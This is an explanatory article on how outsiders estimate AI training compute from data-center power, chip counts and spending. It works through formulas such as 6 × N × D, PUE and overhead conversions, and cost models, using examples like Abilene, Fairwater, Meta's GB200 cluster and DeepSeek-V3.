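# Estimating AI training compute from power, chip counts and spending

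## What training compute is and how it is calculated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Because the totals are so large, they are usually written in the form 1e25, which means 10 to the power of 25. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable, so lawmakers have begun to set thresholds in FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 1e25 FLOP takes on extra duties, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include rules for counting training compute.

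Outsiders can rarely see how much compute a training run used, but power, chips and money are easier to observe. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, keeps a list of large AI data centers based mainly on satellite images, permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology* for the list. Its analysts count the cooling units around a building, and the fans on each unit, to estimate how much heat the computers inside can give off and so how much power they can draw. Air-quality permits add the number and size of the backup generators. Analysts estimate chip counts from sales. Epoch AI's January 2026 tally, based on financial reports and analyst estimates, came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the peak speed of all the chips counted), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million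 H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Spending figures appear in company accounts and in the press.

All of these describe equipment, but a regulator wants to know about a particular model. The same chips may train one model in spring, run experiments for the next in summer and answer customers' questions all year (running a finished model to produce outputs is called inference). Several companies may also rent parts of one building. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center sometimes can't establish who uses it or how much of it each user has, because contracts between AI companies and building owners are often secret.

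### Rates and totals

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Its speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The manufacturer's data sheet lists the chip's peak performance, which is the highest speed it can reach, for each number format. The peak is higher for formats that use fewer bits per number. An H100 peaks at 989e12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and at about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

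A site's capacity is the combined peak performance of all its chips, measured in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of operations performed in training, so it relates to capacity as the megawatt-hours a power station has delivered relate to its megawatts. A site with a capacity of 1e20 FLOP/s could perform at most 8.64e24 operations in a day, and a site a tenth that size could perform as many in ten days. Limiting capacity therefore does not by itself limit the total, or vice versa. *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of proposals for international agreements, lists two that would cap both FLOP for a training run and FLOP/s for a site.

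Average power consumption at the 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers is typically 60–80% of capacity, because equipment is sometimes idle or under maintenance.

In a training run, a developer passes batches of data through a model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, after each batch. The final training run produces the released model. Many experiments usually come before it, and which of these count toward a legal compute total depends on the law. Chips never sustain their peak performance during a run because they have to wait for data from memory, results from other chips, and calculations that must finish before others can start. Utilization is the number of useful operations per second in the run divided by the chips' combined peak performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the European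 Commission's research service, reports that utilization is usually between 20% and 60% for language models.

### The hardware formula

Someone who knows the chips and the length of the run can multiply:

**compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilization**

The calculation can use chip-time, the number of chips multiplied by the seconds, even when the two figures aren't available separately. Developers who publish anything about their hardware often publish just chip-time, in chip-hours.

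The European Commission works through such a case in its guidelines. A language model with one billion parameters, which appears there only as "Model H", took 370,000 hours on H100 chips according to its model card, the fact sheet that a developer publishes with a model. The steps are:

- 370,000 hours × 3,600 = 1.33e9 chip-seconds
- 1.33e9 × 989e12 FLOP/s = 1.32e24 FLOP, if the chips had run at their peak throughout
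- 1.32e24 × 0.5 = 6.6e23 FLOP, at 50% utilization

(The Commission's figure is 6.5e23; the difference is due to rounding.) Of the inputs, only the chip-hours and the chip type come from the developer. The Commission assumed the 50%, and the result is proportional to it, so at 30% the same chip-hours give 4.0e23.

Model H is an easy case in another respect too, because its developer had already separated the hours that belong to the model from everything else its chips did. An outsider who watches a building has no such separation and needs one more factor:

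**compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilization × share**

Here the chip count includes every chip at the site, and the seconds cover the whole period of observation. The share is the fraction of that chip-time used for the training run. It is 1 if the run used every chip for the whole period, and lower if it used only some of the chips or lasted only part of the period. Data sheets and satellite images do not show the share.

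### Counting the operations

A developer can skip the hardware altogether and count the operations that the training required. For a language model the count is close to

**compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, the pieces of text (words or parts of words) that the model processes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this approximation in their study of how performance grows with compute, and it has since become standard.

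The 6 is the number of operations per parameter needed to take one token forward through the model and back. The forward pass is almost all matrix multiplication, which takes two operations per parameter because the chip multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. A layer that turns 1,000 incoming numbers into 1,000 outgoing ones has a million parameters, so it needs about two million operations per token.

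The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to improve the model's prediction. For each layer, it calculates how each parameter affects the error and how each number that entered the layer affects it. The second result is then used to do the same calculations for the preceding layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter. Adding the forward pass's two gives a total of six operations per parameter.

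There are small exceptions. The first layer has no layer before it, so it can skip the second calculation. Updating the parameters also takes some computation, but developers do it only once for each large batch of tokens, so it adds almost nothing per token.

Whether a multiplication and its addition count as one operation or two matters more than either of these. Some authors count them as one, since the chip executes them as one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide for its database of models counts them as two, to match how manufacturers state peak performance. Mixing the conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two, in addition to any real uncertainty.

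"Active" parameters are those used to process a given token. In a dense model, all parameters are active. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so its active parameters can be a small part of the total, and using the total in the formula would overstate the compute accordingly.

The formula also leaves out some of the work in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to the other tokens in the text. That work grows with the length of the text. From the expressions in Kaplan and colleagues it follows that its ratio to the work the formula does count is

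**tokens of context ÷ (12 × width of the model)**

with width meaning the number of values that represent each token inside the model. At a width of 12,000 and texts of 8,000 tokens the omission is about 6%. With texts of 131,000 tokens it would be about 90%, and the simple formula would be a poor guide. (The Commission's guidelines garble this condition. They compare the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width, a test that practically every language model passes.) So far developers have kept long texts to a small part of training. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with some 5% of the training on very long ones, and for that model Erben and colleagues compare 3.8e25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06e25 from a detailed count. That is an error of about 6%, which is tiny beside anything an outsider has to guess.

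### Why the count is the yardstick

Counting uses two numbers that the developer knows almost exactly and requires no assumption about utilization, so Epoch AI prefers it whenever the details are public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also calls it the more precise method in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

Utilization is itself calculated from the operation count. A developer divides the operations that the model required, roughly 6 × N × D, by the operations that the chips could have performed at their peak in the same time. Putting that utilization into the hardware formula therefore gives the original count again. The two methods can disagree only if someone has guessed an input or counted different work.

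To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, and repeating part of it adds fewer. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both exclude these extra operations from training compute, so the factor stays at 6 even when the hardware performs 8 operations per parameter per token.

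Model H shows how 6 × N × D can be used to check a hardware estimate. If a model with one billion parameters took 6.6e23 FLOP to train, the formula implies about 110 trillion training tokens. The Commission does not give a token count for Model H, but the largest count among the other models on its list is 36 trillion. If Model H was trained on that many, the formula gives 2.2e23 FLOP, a third of the hardware estimate, and utilization was about 16% instead of 50%. The run may have been inefficient, or the 370,000 hours may have included work other than passing tokens through the model, but the published figures are not enough to tell which. Either way, an estimate from exact chip-hours on a known chip may well be too high by a factor of three, and the error would go unnoticed without some idea of the token count.

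In most comparisons, the two estimates agree more closely than that. For 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to apply both methods, Erben and colleagues found the estimates 1.4 times apart, give or take 0.68. This sample is favorable, though, because the developers had published details that an outsider starting from a site's power supply would mostly have to infer.

Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend the hardware method for regulation. Developers guard the size of their models and datasets more closely than their chip-hours, and a provider of rented computing can confirm roughly how many chips a customer used without learning anything about the model. The hardware method also works for unusual training techniques for which 6 × N × D is the wrong formula. The European Commission lets developers choose their method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30% in their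 best judgment.

### An invented site

An outside observer watches a hypothetical data center for 90 days to estimate its training compute. The site has 140 MW of facility power, which is the most electrical power it can draw, including cooling and losses. It holds about 670 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers, each with 72 B200 chips.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power to IT power (the part available to the computing equipment) | 140 MW ÷ 1.4 | 100 MW |
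| IT power to chips | 100 MW ÷ about 2.1 kW per chip, with its part of the servers and other IT equipment | about 48,000 chips |
| Chips to capacity | 48,000 × 5e15 FLOP/s (peak, 8-bit format) | 2.4e20 FLOP/s |
| Capacity to the most the site could do | 2.4e20 × 7.8e6 seconds | 1.9e27 FLOP |
| Peak to useful operations | 1.9e27 × 30% utilization | 5.6e26 FLOP |
| Site to training run | 5.6e26 × a share of 1 | 5.6e26 FLOP |

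An observer who knows how much was spent can start at the second row. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and network equipment and the rest for the building, land and utilities. At that price, an owner who has spent $2.6 billion on servers and network equipment would have the same 100 MW. An observer who knows the number of chips from a sales record or a company statement can start at the third row.

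The last row assumes that the whole site worked on one run. If the owner had instead used 24,000 of the chips for the run for 45 of the 90 days, and used the remaining capacity for inference, the share would be a quarter and the training compute would be 1.4e26 FLOP, although the building, the chips and their cost would be the same.

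## From megawatts to a number of chips

Electric power is now harder to obtain than AI chips, according to Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, a paper by engineers at Meta. Operators therefore try to fit as many chips as they can into the power they have, and an outsider who knows the power can work backward to the chips. The calculation has two steps:

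**IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE**

**chips = IT power ÷ (chip TDP × server overhead × IT overhead)**

### From facility power to IT power

Computers use only part of the electricity that enters a data center. The rest runs the pumps, fans and chillers, or turns into heat in the transformers and cables. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity the whole facility uses over some period divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, the facility uses one kilowatt-hour on everything else for every four its computers use.

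Companies that publish a PUE usually give an average, such as Google's 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. But a site needs enough power for its hottest afternoon, when cooling uses the most power, so an estimate that starts from the site's capacity should use the peak PUE, which is facility capacity divided by IT capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers) and 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better evidence about a site. It based these values partly on an industry survey, in which data centers of 30 MW or more had an average PUE of 1.44. Air cooling tends to raise the ratio because it is less efficient than evaporating water.

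The ratio also depends on how much risk the owner accepts. In the data center that Ardestani and colleagues describe, each main switchboard can carry about 3 MW. Meta used to plan for 2.5 MW of computing equipment per switchboard, a peak PUE of 1.2. For its new cluster it planned for 2.7 MW, which is 8% more equipment and a peak PUE of about 1.11, although cooling sometimes took more than the remaining 0.3 MW for short periods in summer.

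Choosing 1.2 instead of 1.4 raises the estimate of IT power by 17%. Confusing facility power with IT power causes a bigger error, and it is easy to do because companies often announce a figure in megawatts without saying which they mean. In April 2026 Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational at a site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its data center list treats this as IT power and puts the facility power at about 300 MW.

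### From IT power to chips

A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is its rated maximum sustained power. It is 700 W for an H100 and 1,200 W for a B200 in a GB200 server. The equipment around each chip also draws power, which the formula accounts for with two multipliers.

Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its AI chips. The rest of the server includes ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, gives a maximum power of about 10.2 kW. The eight chips account for 5.6 kW of that, so the server overhead is 1.82.

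IT overhead is the IT power of the whole site divided by the power of its AI servers. The rest of the IT power goes to equipment such as storage and the switches that connect the servers. Epoch AI uses 1.14 for all chips, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72. It estimates the two overheads combined at 1.74 for that server, and applies the same figure to servers with chips from other makers.

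| | H100 | B200 in a GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip TDP | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Server overhead | 1.82 | about 1.53 |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| IT power per chip | 1.45 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Chips per 100 MW of IT power | about 69,000 | about 48,000 |

Anyone who combines figures from different datasets has to check which overheads they include. An older Epoch AI dataset, which covers GPU clusters, calculates a cluster's peak power as TDP × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE, with no separate IT overhead. The PUE is an average for specialized AI data centers, 1.14 in 2023. This gives 1.45 kW of *facility* power per H100. The newer method gives the same figure for *IT* power, because its IT overhead is also 1.14. It then multiplies by a peak PUE, which brings facility power per H100 to 1.74 kW for a hyperscaler and 2.03 kW for other owners, 20% and 40% more than the older method gives. If the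 owner isn't a hyperscaler, a site with 140 MW of facility power would hold 96,000 H100s by the old formula and 69,000 by the new one. The newer method is better for estimating capacity, because the older one uses an average PUE to calculate a peak.

Both formulas require the chip type, which power alone does not reveal. Unless a company has named its chips, Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of what the company owned at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. It assumes B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs for a Google site that opened in early 2026. Epoch AI revises these inferences as it gets new evidence. In November 2026, its *AI data centers updates* lowered the power estimate for Horinger, a Huawei site, from 184 to 170 MW, and changed the chip estimate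 from 118,000 Ascend 910Cs to 104,700 910Cs and 7,700 910Bs.

Nvidia's product names can make a chip count ambiguous by a factor of two. Strictly, a "GB200" is a module with two B200 chips, so 50,000 GB200s could mean 100,000 chips. But in Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who speak of 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 B200s.

### How observers find the power

Most estimates of power start from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains why AI sites need so much of it. The processors in a GB200 NVL72 draw over 100 kW in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, while a cabinet in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kW. Air can't carry that much heat away, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which takes it out of the computer rooms. The site then releases the heat outdoors,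 usually through an air-cooled chiller or an evaporative cooling tower. The chiller works like a refrigerator and blows outside air over its hot coils. The tower exposes warm water to the air and lets some of it evaporate. Both need large outdoor fans, which satellites can photograph.

Besides counting the units and their fans, an analyst has to identify the type of equipment and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit. This takes images with a resolution of about 30 cm per pixel or better. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which converts these measurements into the heat that one unit can remove. The next step is

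**IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the equipment also has to remove.

One building at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their combined cooling capacity, as estimated with the model, is 210.5 MW. A permit document for the site lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 MW at the industry's usual conversion of 4,396 W for every three gallons per minute. The two figures agree to within 1%, which supports the cooling model but doesn't show how much computing equipment the building contains.

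Public records provide other estimates of a site's power. The backup generators listed in an air-quality permit are often enough to run the whole site at its peak. But some owners, increasingly those of the largest AI sites, install much less backup capacity, so adding up their generators would give too low a figure. Gas turbines need air permits too. Substations, which connect a site to the grid, limit how much grid power it can take, but an owner may build one years before the site needs its full capacity. Building permits and tax agreements can reveal the owner, the floor plans and the planned completion dates.

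None of these records shows whether the computers are running. Drones with thermal cameras can help, because working equipment gives off heat. SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, flew one over Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in August 2026. Microsoft had announced in June that the first facility there was fully operational, but an industry database still listed two of its halls as under construction.

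Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. One such building can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's analysts expect the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

### How accurate the estimates are

How much heat a cooling unit can remove depends on the conditions its owner runs it under. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, its true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where its analysts learned the true capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where they had some other figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure.

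This range probably understates the errors the model would make at a new site. The errors were larger at first, and the analysts then adjusted the model partly to fit the same reference data. Some of the reference figures are also estimates, such as IT power calculated from a chip count. In a further analysis, Epoch AI found that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, this gives an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

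Abilene is the best-documented test. The site has eight similar buildings, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle. Epoch AI had six sources for the site's power, some direct reports and others estimates from cooling equipment or chips. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings totaling 618 MW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That is 103 MW of IT power per building, the same as an earlier figure from Crusoe, the site's developer. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the six sources imply between 99 and 136 MW of IT power, so even the highest is only about a third above Oracle's figure. But Abilene is an easy case, because few sites have six sources and the developer had published both the power and a chip count.

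The analysts were less accurate about when Abilene's buildings came into use. They had expected four buildings, with about 600 MW of facility power, to be running by April 1, 2026. In a satellite image from late March, the third and fourth buildings looked complete, although fewer cars were parked there than beside the two already running. Oracle's statement about 200 MW implied that only those two were operating on April 22, so the estimate had been twice the true figure for three weeks. Epoch AI moved the date for the four buildings to late May.

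At Fairwater, the error came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative towers to the site and got 1.5 GW, which its analysts considered unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which are easy to mistake for evaporative towers from above. The towers at Omaha remove about 15 MW of heat per fan, and Fairwater has 172 slightly larger fans, 20 feet across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. But Fairwater's water stays in a closed loop, and without evaporation a fan of that size removes far less heat.

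Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) still projected 3.3 GW for the site's four buildings, or around a gigawatt each, but described these figures as more speculative than its others. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* put the first building at 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, less than half the earlier figure of around a gigawatt. The new figure is still an estimate, and it fits poorly with the regional grid operator's plans for 1,480 MW of demand from Microsoft in the area in 2026, about twice the 737 MW of IT power estimated for the first two buildings together.

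Published figures can differ widely even for one of the largest sites, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. One version of Epoch AI's data center list gives it 1,246 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives 946 MW. This 1.3-fold difference is within the stated error.

When a company has disclosed the type and number of its chips, the formula can be used in reverse to estimate IT power. Epoch AI considers this more reliable than counting fans, but the information is harder to get.

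### Why rated power is not the power drawn

Everything so far concerns capacity, the most power a site can draw. Metered power would be lower, because AI servers use less than their rated power even under heavy load.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares power measurements from servers that each have eight H100s and a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. Some measurements came from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, and others from published benchmark runs on up to 64 servers.

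| What the server was doing | Power per server | Percentage of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (idle) | 1.8 kW | 18% |
| Training an image classifier that kept waiting for memory | 4.6 kW | 45% |
| Training a model of GPT-3's size, on 64 servers | 7.67 kW | 75% |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model | 7.79 kW | 76% |
| Stress test of all processors | 8.4 kW | 82% |

The training figures are averages. The highest reading at any moment in any run was 8.76 kW, still 14% below the rating.

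If a site's computing equipment draws 76 MW during a training run, dividing by the rated 1.45 kW per H100 gives about 52,000 chips. But if all the equipment is drawing 76% of its rated power, the site really has about 69,000. Electricity planners have the reverse problem of estimating actual demand from rated load. One employee of a Virginia utility told Newkirk and colleagues that when a facility has a claimed 100 MW of rated IT load, the question is "how much demand is that really?" The measurements come from systems with at most 512 chips working together. Commercial training runs use tens of thousands of chips and may behave differently.

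Operators know that servers draw less power than their ratings, so they install more of them. The Meta cluster shows how much this also affects estimates from capacity. It has about 83,000 GB200 GPUs in a data center that Ardestani and colleagues describe as having 150 MW. Their other figures suggest that this is IT power, though they don't say so outright. The site has five buildings with four halls each and three main switchboards per hall, or 60 switchboards in all. Meta used to assume 2.5 MW of computing equipment for each switchboard, which gives a total of exactly 150 MW.

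Meta's planners limited each chip to 960 W, or 80% of its 1,200 W TDP, to get the most computing from the whole cluster. A lower limit slows each chip but leaves power for more of them. According to their simulations, cutting the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W reduces a chip's speed by 5% and its power by 17%, and the additional chips make the cluster as a whole 9% faster. At 900 W, each chip loses 12% of its speed and the cluster's gain shrinks to 6%. The planners also assumed that the parts of a rack would almost never all peak at the same moment, so they set aside only 49 kW for a rack of 36 chips that could draw 72 kW if they did.

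The paper gives the number of chips that would fit into the 150 MW under different plans, which makes it possible to check the formula:

| Plan | Meta's figure | TDP formula |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at 700 W | 108,000 | 103,000 |
| GB200 GPUs at 1,200 W | 74,000 | 72,000 |
| GB200 GPUs at 960 W | 86,000 (83,000 installed) | 72,000 |

When the chips run at their full TDP, the formula gives a chip count within 5% of Meta's plan. Some of this agreement is luck, because the GB200 plans allow 8% more equipment than the nominal 150 MW. With the lower power limit, the cluster has about 16% more chips than the formula predicts. An observer who mistook the 150 MW for facility power and divided it by 1.2 would expect only 60,000 chips, and the true number would be 1.4 times as high.

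An owner can also change the chips' power limit after installing them. Meta measured the power its racks actually drew and raised the limit to 1,020 W, which made training 2–3% faster. Uneven placement of equipment had also left 5–10% of the power unused, because some switchboards reached their limits before others.

A training run's power draw can stay steady even when its chips aren't doing useful work all the time. Thousands of chips pause at the same moment to exchange results, and the sudden drops in demand can disturb the grid. To prevent this, Meta's engineers built a tool that fills the pauses with meaningless calculations, which draw up to about 800 W per chip.

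### The invented site

The estimate of 48,000 B200s for the hypothetical data center with 140 MW of facility power is based on 2.09 kW of IT power per chip and a peak PUE of 1.4, chosen because the owner is not a hyperscaler. The table shows how this number changes when one assumption at a time is wrong.

| What is different | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,000 B200s |
| The peak PUE is 1.2 | 56,000 B200s |
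| The owner needs only 1.8 kW of IT power per chip, as Meta does | 55,000 B200s |
| The 140 MW is IT power, not facility power | 67,000 B200s |
| The 140 MW is average consumption, at 70% of capacity | 68,000 B200s |
| The power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 34,000 or 67,000 B200s |
| The chips are H100s | 69,000 H100s |

Every change in the table raises the count, except an overestimate of the power. The mistakes can add up. If the site had a peak PUE of 1.2 and Meta's power per chip, it would hold about 65,000 B200s, over a third more than the observer's estimate.

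Unlike the other errors, mistaking the chip type shifts the estimates of chip count and computing speed in opposite directions. A site with H100s would have 44% more chips than one with B200s and the same power, but it would be slower, because each H100 has only about 40% of a B200's peak performance in the 8-bit format.

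## From dollars to chips and chip-hours

A reported training cost can mean the purchase price of the hardware, the value the hardware loses during the run, or the rent that a developer without its own chips pays by the chip-hour. The lost value is much less than the purchase price because the owner can keep using the hardware afterward. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run cost about $40 million in lost value and electricity. Mistaking the $40 million for the purchase price would lead to underestimating the number of chips by a factor of about 20.

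Each sum needs its own formula:

**chips = purchase price ÷ cost per chip**

**chip-hours = lost value ÷ value lost per chip-hour**

**chip-hours = rent ÷ price per chip-hour**

### The purchase price

The cost per chip has to include the chip's share of the server and network costs. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a bare GPU by 1.64 for the rest of the server, and again by 1.23 for the network between servers. Dividing a hardware budget by the bare price would therefore give about twice the true number of chips.

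Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and network equipment at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, the equipment at the invented site costs $2.6 billion, or about $54,000 for each of the 48,000 B200s. If the owner announces a total investment of $3.8 billion, the observer first has to subtract $1.2 billion for the building, land and utilities.

Cost per gigawatt also depends on whether the figure refers to server, IT or facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for IT hardware. Dividing by the IT overhead of 1.14 converts these to $38.6 billion and $26.3 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which agree with the estimates of $38 billion and $26 billion. Per gigawatt of facility power, the total cost is about $30 billion.

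Epoch AI uses one cost per watt for all AI chips and all years, because that cost has hardly changed over time. This works well enough for a total over many sites but can mislead for a single site. At $26 billion per gigawatt, $2.6 billion buys either 48,000 B200s or 69,000 H100s (about $38,000 per H100), and it is impossible to tell which from the spending alone.

Prices also differ between buyers and products. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the hardware for nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks at just over $5.6 billion in the United States. If these are GB200 NVL72s, that is about $35,000 per chip, and the invented site's $2.6 billion would buy over 70,000 chips instead of 48,000. The lower price may leave out network equipment, which would explain part of the gap. ChinaTalk also prices a DGX H200, an Nvidia server that draws up to 10.2 kW, at about $450,000. Per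 gigawatt of server power, the racks cost about $19 billion and the DGX H200s about $44 billion, more than twice as much. Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion lies between the two.

The number of chips a dollar buys also depends on the year of purchase. Memory prices rose sharply in early 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. A company's accounts may not show when it got the chips, because an owner who borrows can still be repaying the loan years after the site opens.

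Google's TPUs are the hardest chips to price because Google designs them for its own use. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a GPU of equal performance would have sold for about $12,100. They used the geometric mean of the two, $5,200.

### The value lost during a run

Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it. In their data, the computing that a dollar buys grew by a factor of 1.38 per year, so a chip is worth 72% of its purchase price after one year. For a run of a few months, the loss is close to

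**lost value ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32**

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the initial rate of loss per year (the natural logarithm of 1.38). Over a full year the formula gives a loss of 32% instead of 28%, but few training runs last that long.

A new B200 that cost $54,000 loses about $2 of value per hour. The hypothetical site provides 104 million chip-hours in 90 days, so its hardware, which cost $2.6 billion, loses about $207 million of value in that time. Electricity adds about $17 million if the equipment draws 75% of its rated power, the PUE is 1.25, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.3 cents.

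If the chips were already a year old, the loss would be $149 million. An observer who knew only that sum and assumed the chips were new would underestimate the chip-hours by 28%. Estimated cost rises less than proportionally with the depreciation rate, because faster depreciation raises the fraction of a chip's value lost during the run but also lowers its value at the start. When Cottier and colleagues more than doubled the rate, their cost estimates rose by 30% on average.

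Companies' accounts instead usually spread the purchase price evenly over a number of years that the company chooses. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the building, electricity and a return on the capital, or about $2.00 per B200-hour. The hourly cost would be $3.10 with a three-year lifespan for the IT equipment and $1.70 with a seven-year lifespan. The same yearly cost could therefore represent almost twice as many chip-hours at one company as at another.

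Rents in 2026 did not follow either rule. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that they were 9% to 143% higher than straight-line depreciation over six years would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than it had at the start of the year.

### Rent

Rental prices for the same chip vary with the type of contract. Customers on long contracts commit to paying for months or years. On-demand customers can leave at any time. Spot customers rent spare capacity, which the provider can usually take back at short notice.

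SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange rentals, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. In its survey, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a broader index that combines prices from many kinds of providers. A Russian news report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), cites figures from another price tracker, Silicon Data. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand prices in October 2026, according to a customer notice cited in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

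| Price per chip-hour | Date | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, SemiAnalysis survey | March 2026 | $2.35 | |
| SemiAnalysis index | March (H100) and April (B200) 2026 | $2.80 | $3.68 |
| Silicon Data | August 2026 | nearly $3 | $5.50–5.80 |
| Nebius, on demand | October 2026 | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| Amazon, spot | early 2026 | | $14 |

The H100 prices are within a factor of two of each other, but the highest B200 price is almost four times the lowest. Some of that spread is due to timing, since rents rose during the year, but the price trackers also disagree. Silicon Data's B200 price was just under $5 in January and rose about 15% by August. Ornn's data, which Andreessen Horowitz used, showed a 120% rise between January and a later date in 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $9.52 in late November, though an "implied"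 price is not necessarily one that anybody paid.

Posted prices are a particularly poor guide to the cost of large training runs. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers often rent 50 or 100 MW at a time for four or five years, and that customers and providers negotiate most prices in private. A tenant renting the whole invented site would probably have such a contract. Old prices can also persist, as in early 2026, when some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

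According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it had gone to renting B200s, it would have paid for 1.2 million chips around the clock during the quarter at $3.68 per chip-hour, or 530,000 at $8.50. Neither estimate separates the chips that trained models from those that ran them for customers.

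Confusing the three kinds of cost causes even larger errors than choosing the wrong rent. Suppose the press reports that a 90-day training run on B200s cost $500 million:

| What the $500 million paid for | Calculation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the hardware | $500 million ÷ $54,000 × 2,160 hours | 20 million |
| Renting the chips | $500 million ÷ $5.65 | 88 million |
| Value lost by new hardware | $500 million ÷ $2 | 250 million |

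### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a training cost of $5.576 million for its model DeepSeek-V3. The calculation was

**2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million**

The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and the $2 was an assumed rental price. The total is easy to convert back into chip-hours only because DeepSeek published that price. An outsider who knew just the total and applied the 2026 H100 prices of $2.35 to $4.50 would get between 1.2 and 2.4 million chip-hours.

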